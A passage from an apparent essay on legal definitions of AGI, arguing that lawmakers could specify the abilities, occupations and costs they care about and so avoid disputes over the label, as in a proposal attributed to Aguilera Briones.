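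Another weakness of capability lists is that lawmakers can list only the capabilities they have thought of. Some effects also come from the breadth of a system's abilities. If AI could do nearly every kind of office work, displaced workers would have few similar jobs to move to, even if none of the system's abilities was dangerous alone. A law about that situation would need some measure of how much work AI could do. But legislators could specify the occupations, quality and cost directly, and would then have little reason to add that such a system was an AGI.

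Aguilera Briones's proposal and the opposing view are therefore closer than they appear. The proposal applies only where something depends on the label, and it lets safety research proceed without the label. If a contract or law already refers to AGI, somebody has to settle what the term means and who decides. People drafting a new contract or law can avoid that dispute by describing the abilities and effects they care about.
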